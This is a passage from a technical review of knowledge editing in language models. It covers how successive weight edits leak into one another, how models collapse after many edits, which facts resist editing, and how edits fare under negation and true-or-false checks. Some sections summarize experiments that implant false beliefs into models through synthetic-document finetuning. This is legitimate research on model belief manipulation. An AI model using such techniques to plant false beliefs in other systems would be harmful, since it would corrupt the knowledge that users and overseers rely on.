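The leakage formula for a single edit also describes what a second edit does to the first. Suppose the first edit stores the value v₁ at the key k₁, so that W₁k₁ = v₁. The second edit has the key k₂ and the correction d₂ = v₂ − W₁k₂, which is its new value minus the one that k₂ retrieved before. Afterwards,

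W₂k₁ = v₁ + r₂d₂, with r₂ = (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

If the leakage ratio r₂ is 0.2, the second edit moves the first fact's stored value by a fifth of the second edit's correction. One such shift will often leave the answer unchanged. But every later edit adds its own:

Wₙk₁ = v₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + … + rₙdₙ

How fast this sum grows depends on the directions of the corrections. Suppose all the corrections have the same length and all the ratios are 0.2. If the corrections point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of their number, so it takes about 25 later edits to move the first fact by the length of a whole correction. If they all point the same way, it takes only five. With ratios of 0.01, it takes about 10,000 edits in unrelated directions, or 100 in the same direction.

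The same sum applies to a fact learned in training, with that fact's key in place of k₁. The model's answer changes once the accumulated shift exceeds the old answer's lead, so edits should tend to overwrite weakly held facts first.

### Growing weights

The calculation above assumes that corrections stay the same length, but in practice they get longer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain this with the norm of the edited matrix, ‖W‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If C is the identity matrix, one edit changes the norm as follows:

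‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In the reported measurements, both values lengthened as the matrix grew, and the new one lengthened faster. The search for a new value starts from the old one, so a larger matrix makes the search start from a longer value, and the result enlarges the matrix further.

This feedback multiplies the squared norm by a roughly constant factor at each edit, so the norm grows exponentially. With an invented factor of 1.001, 4,000 edits would multiply the squared norm by 55 and the norm itself by 7.4. If corrections lengthened in proportion to the norm, an edit with a leakage ratio of 0.2 would then move another fact by one and a half times the length of an early correction. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly with the number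 of edits.

Later layers also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. On 1,000 prompts unrelated to the edits, the hidden states at the edited layer had shifted and spread out much more after 500 MEMIT edits than after 100.

### Gradual and sudden collapse in the 2024 studies

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tracked how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J changed over series of 1,000 CounterFact edits. No subject appeared twice in a series, so no edit directly replaced an earlier one.

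With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model slowly lost earlier edits, its neighbourhood score declined steadily, and its GLUE scores slipped. Then a single edit erased most earlier edits and left the model unable to do any of the GLUE tasks.

This collapse can happen without accumulated edits. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same "disabling edits" to a fresh model, the edits broke it at once and moved its weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEMIT, by contrast, sudden forgetting began after about 1,400 edits in a series of 2,000 single edits to GPT-J, and the edit that triggered it did no such damage when the researchers made it first. Before its collapse, MEMIT also forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

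Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, studied collapse after one edit more systematically. In their opening example, a ROME edit stating that Elon Musk acquired Twitter left GPT-J unable to write coherent text. To find other cases, they made each CounterFact edit in a fresh copy of the model. Running benchmarks on every copy would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. A text's perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises when the model predicts the text badly.

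The 30 copies of GPT-J with the highest perplexity all did much worse on three benchmarks. Single ROME edits from CounterFact also caused GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B to collapse. To test whether perplexity could serve as a warning sign, Yang and colleagues then produced 23 versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and found that benchmark scores generally fell as perplexity rose. One ROME edit raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 successive fine-tuning edits raised it only to 97.

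Part of ROME's fragility probably came from the inconsistent handling of keys in its original code. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive when both vectors are the same, but if they differ it can come close to zero and make the update enormous. This inconsistency can't explain the failures of other methods. Nearly all the editing methods that Yang and colleagues tried broke their models within dozens of successive edits, though the facts they edited were chosen because editing them had already caused a collapse.

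Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how editing affects arithmetic, reasoning, world knowledge and safety. Most editing methods preserved Llama-2-7B's abilities for fewer than 20 single edits, while PMET preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered any input with an empty string or random characters. The researchers also edited six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and ROME did less damage to the larger ones. MEMIT's effect did not seem to depend on size, but the Pythia models in that comparison scored only about 25–28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they had little ability to lose.

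An early remedy was to make each edit smaller. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced RECT, which sets most elements of the weight change to zero. When RECT kept 40% of the elements, GPT-2 XL performed better on most tasks, including summarization and question answering, than it did after unrestricted editing. Keeping only 20% risked removing part of the edit.

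### Anchoring the norm

RECT limits the size of the change but not the length of the value that the edit stores, so the norm can still grow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues' method, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), limits that length directly. It first makes 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model to find the typical length τ of a new value, and then rescales every later value to that length:

v ← τ × v / ‖v‖

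If the matrix has grown so much that old values are longer than τ, the next edit shrinks it.

The researchers measured how long each editor lasted by its collapse point, the first checkpoint where the overall CounterFact score was 60 or lower. They edited one fact at a time, for up to 20,877 edits. PRUNE is another editor that restricts how the weights change.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with NAS | GPT-J | GPT-J with NAS |
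|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse | 17,000 | no collapse |

NAS changes only the length of the stored values, so the delay is good evidence that norm growth causes collapse. Norm growth can't be the only cause, since three of the four editors still collapsed with NAS.

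An editor's collapse point also depends on the model and the order of the edits. AlphaEdit lasted for four times as many edits on GPT-J as on Llama-3-8B before collapsing. After 1,500 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 81.8 in the normal order and 54.7 when the edits with the largest weight changes came first. With NAS, scores ranged from 84.9 to 87.7 across different orders.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that NAS raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%. They made this comparison at each original editor's collapse point, which is where the difference is likely to look largest. The results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B after all 20,877 edits are more informative:

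| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

NAS almost entirely prevented edits from failing or disappearing, as measured by the two-answer comparison, but it was much less effective at preserving neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit with NAS had a specificity of 86.6% when each edit was made in a fresh model, so most of the drop to 60.4% comes from the accumulation of edits. The two-edit calculation suggests that this happens because limiting the length of the stored values keeps corrections from growing but doesn't change the leakage ratios.

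NAS also improved two newer editors on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata. After 32,541 single edits to the same model, ENCORE's average score was 63.5 with NAS and 3.8 without it, while LyapLock's was 60.5 with NAS and 49.0 without it.

### Choosing which layers to change

HiEdit builds on RLEdit, which trains a small network to turn ordinary training gradients into weight changes. RLEdit trains this network on whole series of edits, with an objective that also covers recent earlier edits and unrelated inputs. HiEdit adds a second network that selects half of the available layers for each fact. The table gives results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B after 8,000 single edits.

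| Method | zsRE, efficacy | zsRE, edited retention | CounterFact, new answer above old | CounterFact, new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.6 | 38.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 9.1 | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 70.7 | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 75.2 | 66.5 | 31.7 |

HiEdit mainly improves retention. Across all 8,000 zsRE edits, efficacy and generalization averaged 81.0% for HiEdit and 80.5% for RLEdit. The earliest edits scored about 6 points below that average with HiEdit and 10 points below it with RLEdit. When Wang and colleagues selected layers at random instead, efficacy stayed at 80.1% but retention fell to 68.0%.

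On CounterFact, AlphaEdit had the highest efficacy of the three editors under the two-answer comparison but the lowest under the stricter measure, which requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction. HiEdit scored highest on the stricter measure, but it succeeded on fewer than a third of the edits.

The zsRE figures for unrelated facts are hard to interpret. Specificity, which counts correct answers about these facts, was 48.4% with HiEdit and 38.6% for the unedited model, and preserving existing knowledge can't explain that increase. Thousands of edits in question form may teach a base model how to answer questions, which could hide a loss of facts. A successful zsRE edit also doesn't show that the model will use the new fact outside question answering. Gupta and colleagues found that about 70% of the facts they had successfully edited as questions didn't appear when they asked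 the model to complete a sentence instead. For example, a model edited to answer that Herb Pomeroy attended Harvard still wrote that he had attended "the college of Oxford University".

### Storing edits outside the weights

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) does not change the model's weights. It keeps an external table in which each entry has a key, computed from the edit's prompt, and a vector that produces the new answer when added to one layer's output. For every incoming prompt, HoReN computes a key in the same way and finds the stored key with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B), it adds that key's vector. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

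Before this comparison, HoReN moves the incoming key a small step towards a weighted average of the stored keys, in which the closest keys count most. This step helps paraphrases reach the threshold, and it raised generalization from 33% to 93% after 1,000 zsRE edits. GRACE, an older method of this kind, kept 99% of its edits and nearly all unrelated answers, but its generalization was only 5–7%. GRACE avoided overwriting largely because it responded to little beyond the exact wording of each edit.

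Fang, Xie and Ran made 50,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B. Efficacy stayed above 99% and generalization above 91%, but locality, the share of output tokens on unrelated questions that matched the unedited model's, fell from 100% to 89%. AlphaEdit's locality on the same test fell from 65% after 2,000 edits to 3% after 5,000. This drop roughly agrees with the collapse point of 4,000 edits on Llama-3-8B and with Suresh and Hariharan's finding that AlphaEdit deteriorates after about 5,000 edits.

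HoReN's remaining loss comes from unrelated questions that sometimes match a stored key and trigger the wrong entry, rather than from overwriting in the weights. The original facts are still in the model. False matches become more likely as entries are added. If each key had a two-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a given question, independently of the others, 50,000 keys would produce a false match for about 10% of questions.

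False matches are much more common when the questions resemble the edits. On WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions share subjects with the edited facts, HoReN's locality was 68% after 500 edits and 63% after 3,000. Most of that loss had occurred by 500 edits, so it reflects the difficulty of telling related questions apart more than the number of edits. AlphaEdit scored 27% and 17% on the same tests. HoReN's table also grows by about 4 million parameters per 1,000 edits, and after 1,000 edits a query took 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 for AlphaEdit.

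### Whether perplexity and benchmarks register lost facts

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so the loss of one fact hardly changes it. Suppose a test text of 10,000 tokens contains "The Louvre is in Paris", and an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" there from 0.35 to 0.0035. The average negative log-probability rises by 4.6/10,000, which takes a perplexity of 20 to about 20.01. If the text doesn't mention the Louvre, perplexity may not change at all. Yang and colleagues intend perplexity only to monitor for drastic changes.

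Benchmarks of general ability can also fail to detect lost knowledge, because tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive don't require facts such as where the Louvre is. In the MEMIT series of Gupta and colleagues, GPT-J kept its GLUE scores while it lost earlier edits and its neighbourhood score fell. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its sudden collapse, so the order in which losses appear depends on the model. More recently, with NAS, Llama-3-8B's scores on most GLUE tasks remained stable through all 20,877 edits, while its specificity on CounterFact fell by 29 points.

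Fact tests can also miss a general collapse. Yang and colleagues compared two single edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto failed the locality test, but the edited model had a perplexity of 68 and scored 70.8% on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing gives 50%. An edit that changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft passed the locality test with a perfect score, but that model had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 54.6% on PIQA.

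## Which facts resist an edit and which are damaged by it

Success rates and specificity scores are averages over thousands of edits, so they hide large differences between facts. Some edits fail, and some damage most of the related facts while others damage few. Researchers have looked for properties of a fact that predict these outcomes before the edit. The first study to find a clear correlation found it with how firmly the model held the new answer before the edit, although its hold on the old answer was the more obvious candidate.

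### Improbable new answers

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, compared two quantities for each edit:

perplexingness = −log P(new answer) before the edit

ineffectiveness = −log P(new answer) after the edit

The study used 2,000 CounterFact records per model. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the two quantities. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

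| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are statistically significant, but with 2,000 facts even a correlation of 0.06 is significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is 41% for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large and 0.4% for ROME on GPT-J.

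The two quantities also tend to correlate by construction. An edit that did nothing would leave every probability unchanged and give a correlation of exactly 1, so a high correlation may only mean that the editing method is weak. The exceptions on GPT-J fit this reading. In Baghel and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT edits failed far less often on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL, which leaves little variation to predict on GPT-J.

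Ge and colleagues also built a set of 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain yields a specific edit (a British Shorthair is a kind of dog) and an abstract one (a cat is a kind of plant). All three models assigned lower probability to the abstract falsehoods than to the specific ones. MEMIT was significantly less effective on the abstract edits in both GPT-2 models, as was ROME in GPT-2 XL, but fine-tuning and LoRA showed no such difference. On GPT-J, no method showed the difference, and the correlations for ROME and MEMIT were no longer significant.

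A later study, *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), supports the result about abstraction. It applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using facts that GPT-4o had sorted into broad, intermediate and specific ones. Edits to specific facts could reach nearly perfect accuracy, while edits to broad ones levelled off at a lower accuracy. Facts about history resisted editing more than facts about biology, economics or physics. The study didn't compare facts by prior probability, so it doesn't replicate the correlation itself.

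Ge and colleagues also checked the probability of the old answer and report briefly that it did not correlate significantly with the outcome. On their evidence, an edit is hard when the model gives the new answer a low probability, and how firmly it holds the old answer makes no visible difference.

### How far a belief moves and where it ends up

The online post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to train Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on three false claims: that cake batter needs frozen butter, that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the result of a mathematical expression depends on location. A linear probe on the hidden states, fitted to separate true statements from false ones, scored each statement between 0 and 1 before and after training.

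For each claim, the author tested 20 statements that should become more likely, their 20 negations and 20 unrelated controls. Statements that started with a low probability rose most, and those that started with a high probability fell most. The rank correlation between a statement's initial probability and its shift averaged −0.67 for the statements that should become more likely and −0.39 for the negations. The author concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

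That conclusion is stronger than the correlation supports. The shift is the final score minus the prior, so correlating the shift with the prior partly compares the prior with itself. If the final scores had the same spread as the priors but were otherwise unrelated to them, the expected correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The scale is also bounded, so a score of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9. The controls showed no systematic trend, so noise in the probe can't be the whole explanation, but the figures don't show that extreme beliefs are less stable than moderate ones.

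Which facts appear to resist an edit also depends on whether one measures how far the probe's score moved or where it ended up. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the baking claim, from 0.40 to 0.94 for the mathematical claim and from 0.85 to 0.94 for the dwarf planet claim. The baking claim moved four times as far as the dwarf planet claim but was the only one still below 0.5. Ge and colleagues measured where the new answer ended up, so the two studies can both be right. Three claims are too few to be sure, and the probe is a loose measure of belief, since it scored the mathematical claim at 0.68 in the untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

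Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that implanted facts held up poorly under challenge when they contradicted strong world knowledge. Implanted facts dated after the model's training also held up poorly, even though the model had no prior belief about them to overcome.

### Facts that were frequent in training

Researchers who looked at how often facts occur in training data did find that the old answer affects whether an edit succeeds. *LMEnt* (2025) tested edits made in the prompt, such as stating that the capital of France is Rome and then asking for the capital. These edits succeeded most often when the subject and the old answer had rarely appeared together in training. Success was 58–78% at the first checkpoint, but after about one pass through the data, strong associations had become hard to change this way.

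The best evidence comes from unlearning, which suppresses an answer without installing another. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to get questions about certain people wrong. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for frequent and infrequent people alike. But when the model completed sentences from the biographies instead, it kept about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent group. Krishnan and colleagues set the frequencies themselves, so this result is more than a correlation. They also found that rarely mentioned capitals of countries were easier to remove from OLMo-7B.

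*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar result in two models that process images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining decayed much more slowly.

Ge and colleagues may have found nothing because they scored only the edited prompt. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) divides CounterFact by how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. ROME and MEMIT edits to popular subjects succeeded almost as often as others on the edited prompt, but on paraphrases their success rates were about 14 points (ROME) and 11 points (MEMIT) below the average. The old answer's strength may therefore show only when the wording changes. The standard datasets also contain many facts that models barely hold. In 16% of CounterFact records and 43% of zsRE records, a Llama model gave the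 old answer no higher probability than the new one before any edit.

Frequency can also help an update. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that in continued pretraining, models learned new facts about frequently mentioned entities, at least for a while, and almost nothing about rare ones. It seems that a model can connect new facts about a popular subject to more existing knowledge, even if the subject's old facts are harder to change.

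### Surprising text spreads further

Improbable new answers also predict damage elsewhere. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short passages, one at a time. Each passage contained one of 12 keywords. After learning that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water as vermilion. The researchers called this priming and measured it as

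priming = average of P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, here colours. The less probable the keyword was in its own passage before training, the more it spread. Priming was common below a probability of about 0.001 and slight above it, in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

Unlike the two correlations above, this one isn't built in. All 110 passages with the same keyword share the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities on those prompts, so only the passage differs.

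Sun and colleagues then rewrote the 48 passages that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate phrases that led up to the keyword and made it more probable. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the passages. The rewriting also changed the passages' length and wording, but plain paraphrases reduced priming less. The mechanism is unknown. If the result carries over to weight editing, tests on CounterFact, whose answers are deliberately improbable, would overstate the leakage from true updates.

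### Well-connected subjects and popular answers

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, used invented facts to avoid the untidiness of real text. They generated networks of 200 entities and 50 relations, wrote each fact as three tokens, and trained small GPT-2 models until they knew about 99% of the facts. Some were Erdős–Rényi networks, where every pair of entities was equally likely to be connected, and others were Barabási–Albert networks, where a few entities had very many connections, as in real knowledge graphs. They edited facts with ROME and measured the damage as the drop in accuracy.

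The first two columns of figures are rank correlations with the damage. The remaining columns compare facts about the edited subject that changed with those that did not.

| Network and layers | Subject's connections | Change in subject's vector | Relation similarity, changed / intact | Object density, changed / intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
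| Erdős–Rényi, 12 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 24 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Barabási–Albert, 6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| Barabási–Albert, 12 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Barabási–Albert, 24 | 0.94 | −0.05 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.40 |

The correlations for well-connected subjects are very high, but this probably partly reflects how many facts each subject has. As the leakage formula predicts, ROME changed most of the facts that shared the edited subject and kept over 99% of those that shared only the relation. A subject with 40 facts therefore has ten times as many that an edit can change as a subject with four. In the Erdős–Rényi networks, where the number of connections varies less, the correlation is weak.

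Takahashi and colleagues interpret the second column as a sign of how robustly the model embeds a subject, with firmer embeddings requiring larger changes to edit. But they measured the change after the edit, so it can't be used for prediction, and the relationship was absent in one of the six models.

Facts were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one, with a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. Object density measures how closely other answers surround a fact's answer in the model's final layer, since crowded answers should be easier to displace. The difference in density between changed and unchanged facts was tiny in most models and reversed in one. In the 12-layer Barabási–Albert model, the two density distributions differ significantly, although their means are 0.624 and 0.622.

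Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied real facts in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* and measured popularity by the answer instead of the subject. They built a graph of 432,562 Wikidata facts and counted how many share each answer. After LoRA updates, all four current models tested (2 to 31 billion weights) went from right to wrong more often on facts with popular answers than on facts with rare ones. Similar names explained almost none of this (a correlation of 0.05).

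One possible reason is that a model can get a fact right by favouring a common answer, such as "United States", whatever the subject. An update that disturbed this preference would change the model's answers on facts it got right only in this way.

Zhang and colleagues also report that updates *to* popular facts generally spread more errors, but their evidence is mixed. In a separate experiment with ten updates per group, updates to rare facts did more damage, flipping 85.1% of the related facts, compared with 80.5% for updates to popular ones. The same experiment tested a remedy that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on 100 chosen prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0% with popular prompts, 71.6% with rare ones and 74.7% with random ones. The better result for rare prompts than for random ones suggests that popularity isn't all that matters.

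### Several edits to one subject

CounterFact has 1.1 records per subject on average, so it hardly tests the effect of making several edits to the same subject, such as changing both an athlete's team and nationality. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) made the same total number of MEMIT edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Efficacy and paraphrase success fell as the number of edits per subject rose, while the neighbourhood score and perplexity stayed flat.

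They then built a larger benchmark with 4.9 facts per subject and tested six editors on three models. ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored much lower when all edits concerned one subject. The scores of fine-tuning and two other methods hardly changed, but they had been lower to begin with. When the first and last edits in a series shared a subject, the first edit was damaged most.

An edit can damage other facts about the same subject because they share a key. Duan and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such keys. At a leakage ratio of 1, a second ROME edit completely replaces the first edit's stored value, v₁, with its own, v₂. The first edit then survives only as far as v₂ preserves it, which the search for v₂ doesn't require. If MEMIT makes both edits in one batch, its least-squares solution moves the stored value towards the midpoint of v₁ and v₂, which may satisfy neither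 edit. The neighbourhood score doesn't reflect this loss because its prompts concern other subjects, which have other keys.

### Truth and falsehood after training on false facts

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also tests 40 plainly true or false statements unrelated to the implanted claims, for example that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the probe's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

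| Training data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Baking (40,000 documents) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet (60,000) | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics by location (80,000) | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel bookings (80,000) | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations (80,000) | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Correct mathematics problems (80,000) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

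The gap also narrowed in the 3-billion model, from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79, and refitting the probe after training didn't remove the effect. The post describes this as truth becoming less linearly separable, but a threshold between 0.03 and 0.70 might still sort nearly every statement correctly, because a gap between averages doesn't measure the error rate. In the larger model the average probe score fell for true statements, while in the smaller one it rose for false statements.

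Falsehood may not be the cause either. Ordinary mathematics problems narrowed the gap more than the baking documents did, and among the false claims, the gap shrank as the number of documents grew. Sutradhar and Roger provide some independent support with a different test, which compares the probability of "real" for 24 real and 24 fictional entities. Models they trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to distinguish real entities from fictional ones, though their scores on standard benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's.

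### Other properties that vary with confidence

Facts that a model holds firmly tend to differ from other facts in several ways. They often concern popular entities, which may have longer names. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that most entities in the popular part of the RippleEdits dataset have several tokens and that MEMIT often fails on them for this reason. These failures might be wrongly attributed to popularity. Length can also create a correlation on its own between an answer's total probability before and after an edit, because a long answer has a low total probability both times.

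Relation type can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model gives capitals an average probability of 0.9 and occupations 0.4, and edits succeed for 60% of the capitals and 90% of the occupations. Across all the facts, higher confidence then goes with more failed edits, even if confidence makes no difference within either group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the frequency of a relation from the popularity of its answers.

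Some designs remove part of this problem. Takahashi and colleagues gave every name a single token, but used toy models. Krishnan and colleagues varied frequency directly in one experiment and held the relation fixed in another, but they removed facts instead of replacing them. Sun and colleagues changed the probability of the new answer, not the old one. None of these studies raised a model's confidence in an old answer while holding popularity, length and relation fixed, and then edited the weights. That experiment would be needed to show that firmness itself makes a fact resist an edit.

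## Tests of meaning: negation, true-or-false judgement and implied facts

Suppose an edit changes what a model gives as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. If the model now writes "English" after almost any prompt that names her, it would pass the efficacy and paraphrase tests even if it had learned only to connect her name with that word. To check whether it has learned the new fact, researchers use prompts that call for a different answer. They add "not", ask whether a statement is true, or ask about something that follows from the edit.

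### Negated edits and negated queries

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET, PRUNE and RECT, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. Each edit used either a plain statement ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") or its negation ("is not English"). The test prompts were also either plain, ending in "is", or negated, ending in "is not".

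In all four combinations, they counted how often the model's output exactly matched the edit's new answer, here "English". This test is stricter than the usual comparison with the old answer. The table gives the percentages for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain query | Plain edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, plain query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
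| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

If the model had learned what the edits mean, the new answer would rarely appear when the query conflicts with the edit. On CounterFact, it appeared for 69.4% of the negated queries with one editor and for 66.9% to 76.7% with the other eight. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits exploit shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack makes an image classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

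The result is less surprising because these methods edit what the model retrieves at "Darrieux", before it reads "is" or "is not". Only later processing can take the "not" into account. It did so to some extent on CounterFact, where the new answer appeared 29 points less often after "is not" than after "is".

Wiki-Counterfact's score on negated queries is unusually low, at 6.2%, but this is poor evidence that the edits respected the negation. (The paper's text says negated scores are usually higher on this dataset than elsewhere, but its tables show the opposite.) By the usual two-answer comparison, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 80.3% of the negated queries. So on roughly three quarters of them, the new answer beat the old one but some third continuation was the most probable. Liu and colleagues don't show what the models wrote instead, but the low score probably reflects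 how many other words can follow "not" in these prompts.

### What an unedited model would answer

The negated queries are also hard to interpret, because an edited model may still hold the old fact. Edits often fail to carry over to new wordings, so a model edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English might fall back on French when the query says "is not". It could then naturally write "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", which is true in the real world. Liu and colleagues count every such answer as a hallucination.

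The paper reports no results for the unedited model on the negated queries, so the size of the edits' effect is unknown. The edits would have added only about 9 percentage points to reach 69.4% if the unedited model already wrote "English" after 60% of the negated prompts, but about 67 points if it did so after 2%.

The reverse experiment is stronger evidence. After an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, a model that kept the original fact would answer the plain query with "French". Models edited with MEMIT gave the denied answer to 81.5% of these CounterFact queries. This experiment also lacks a figure for the unedited model, but in the HiEdit experiments an unedited Llama-3-8B ranked the new answer first on only 1.0% of CounterFact prompts. Almost all of the 81.5% must therefore come from the edits.

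In an earlier experiment, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's log-probability after plain and negated prompts. The two gains rose together almost linearly. An edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen also made "Syria" more likely after "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of". Because the gains are measured against the unedited model, a belief left over from training can't explain them.

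Some of the trouble with negation exists before any editing. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models often misclassify negated text as containing hallucinations. Editing 1,000 negated facts into the models with AlphaEdit improved their judgements of negated text only slightly.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trained a small model from scratch on statements that included "not" and checked how far its probabilities departed from the rule P(not A) = 1 − P(A). The average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. The edits barely worsened the model's handling of negation because it was already poor.

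### True-or-false judgements

Liu and colleagues' other test turns the edit into a statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer only "True" or "False". The correct answer is "True", so a learned tendency to write "English" does not help the model. The table shows MEMIT's results as percentages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5, efficacy | Qwen2.5, judged true | Llama-3, judged true |
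|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 14.9 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 60.9 |

Qwen2.5 produced the new answer for 93.4% of the CounterFact edits but accepted only 37.3% of the matching statements. The drop suggests that most of the edits were superficial, but a model that tends to answer "False" to any statement would show the same drop. An instruction to be strict could easily encourage that tendency.

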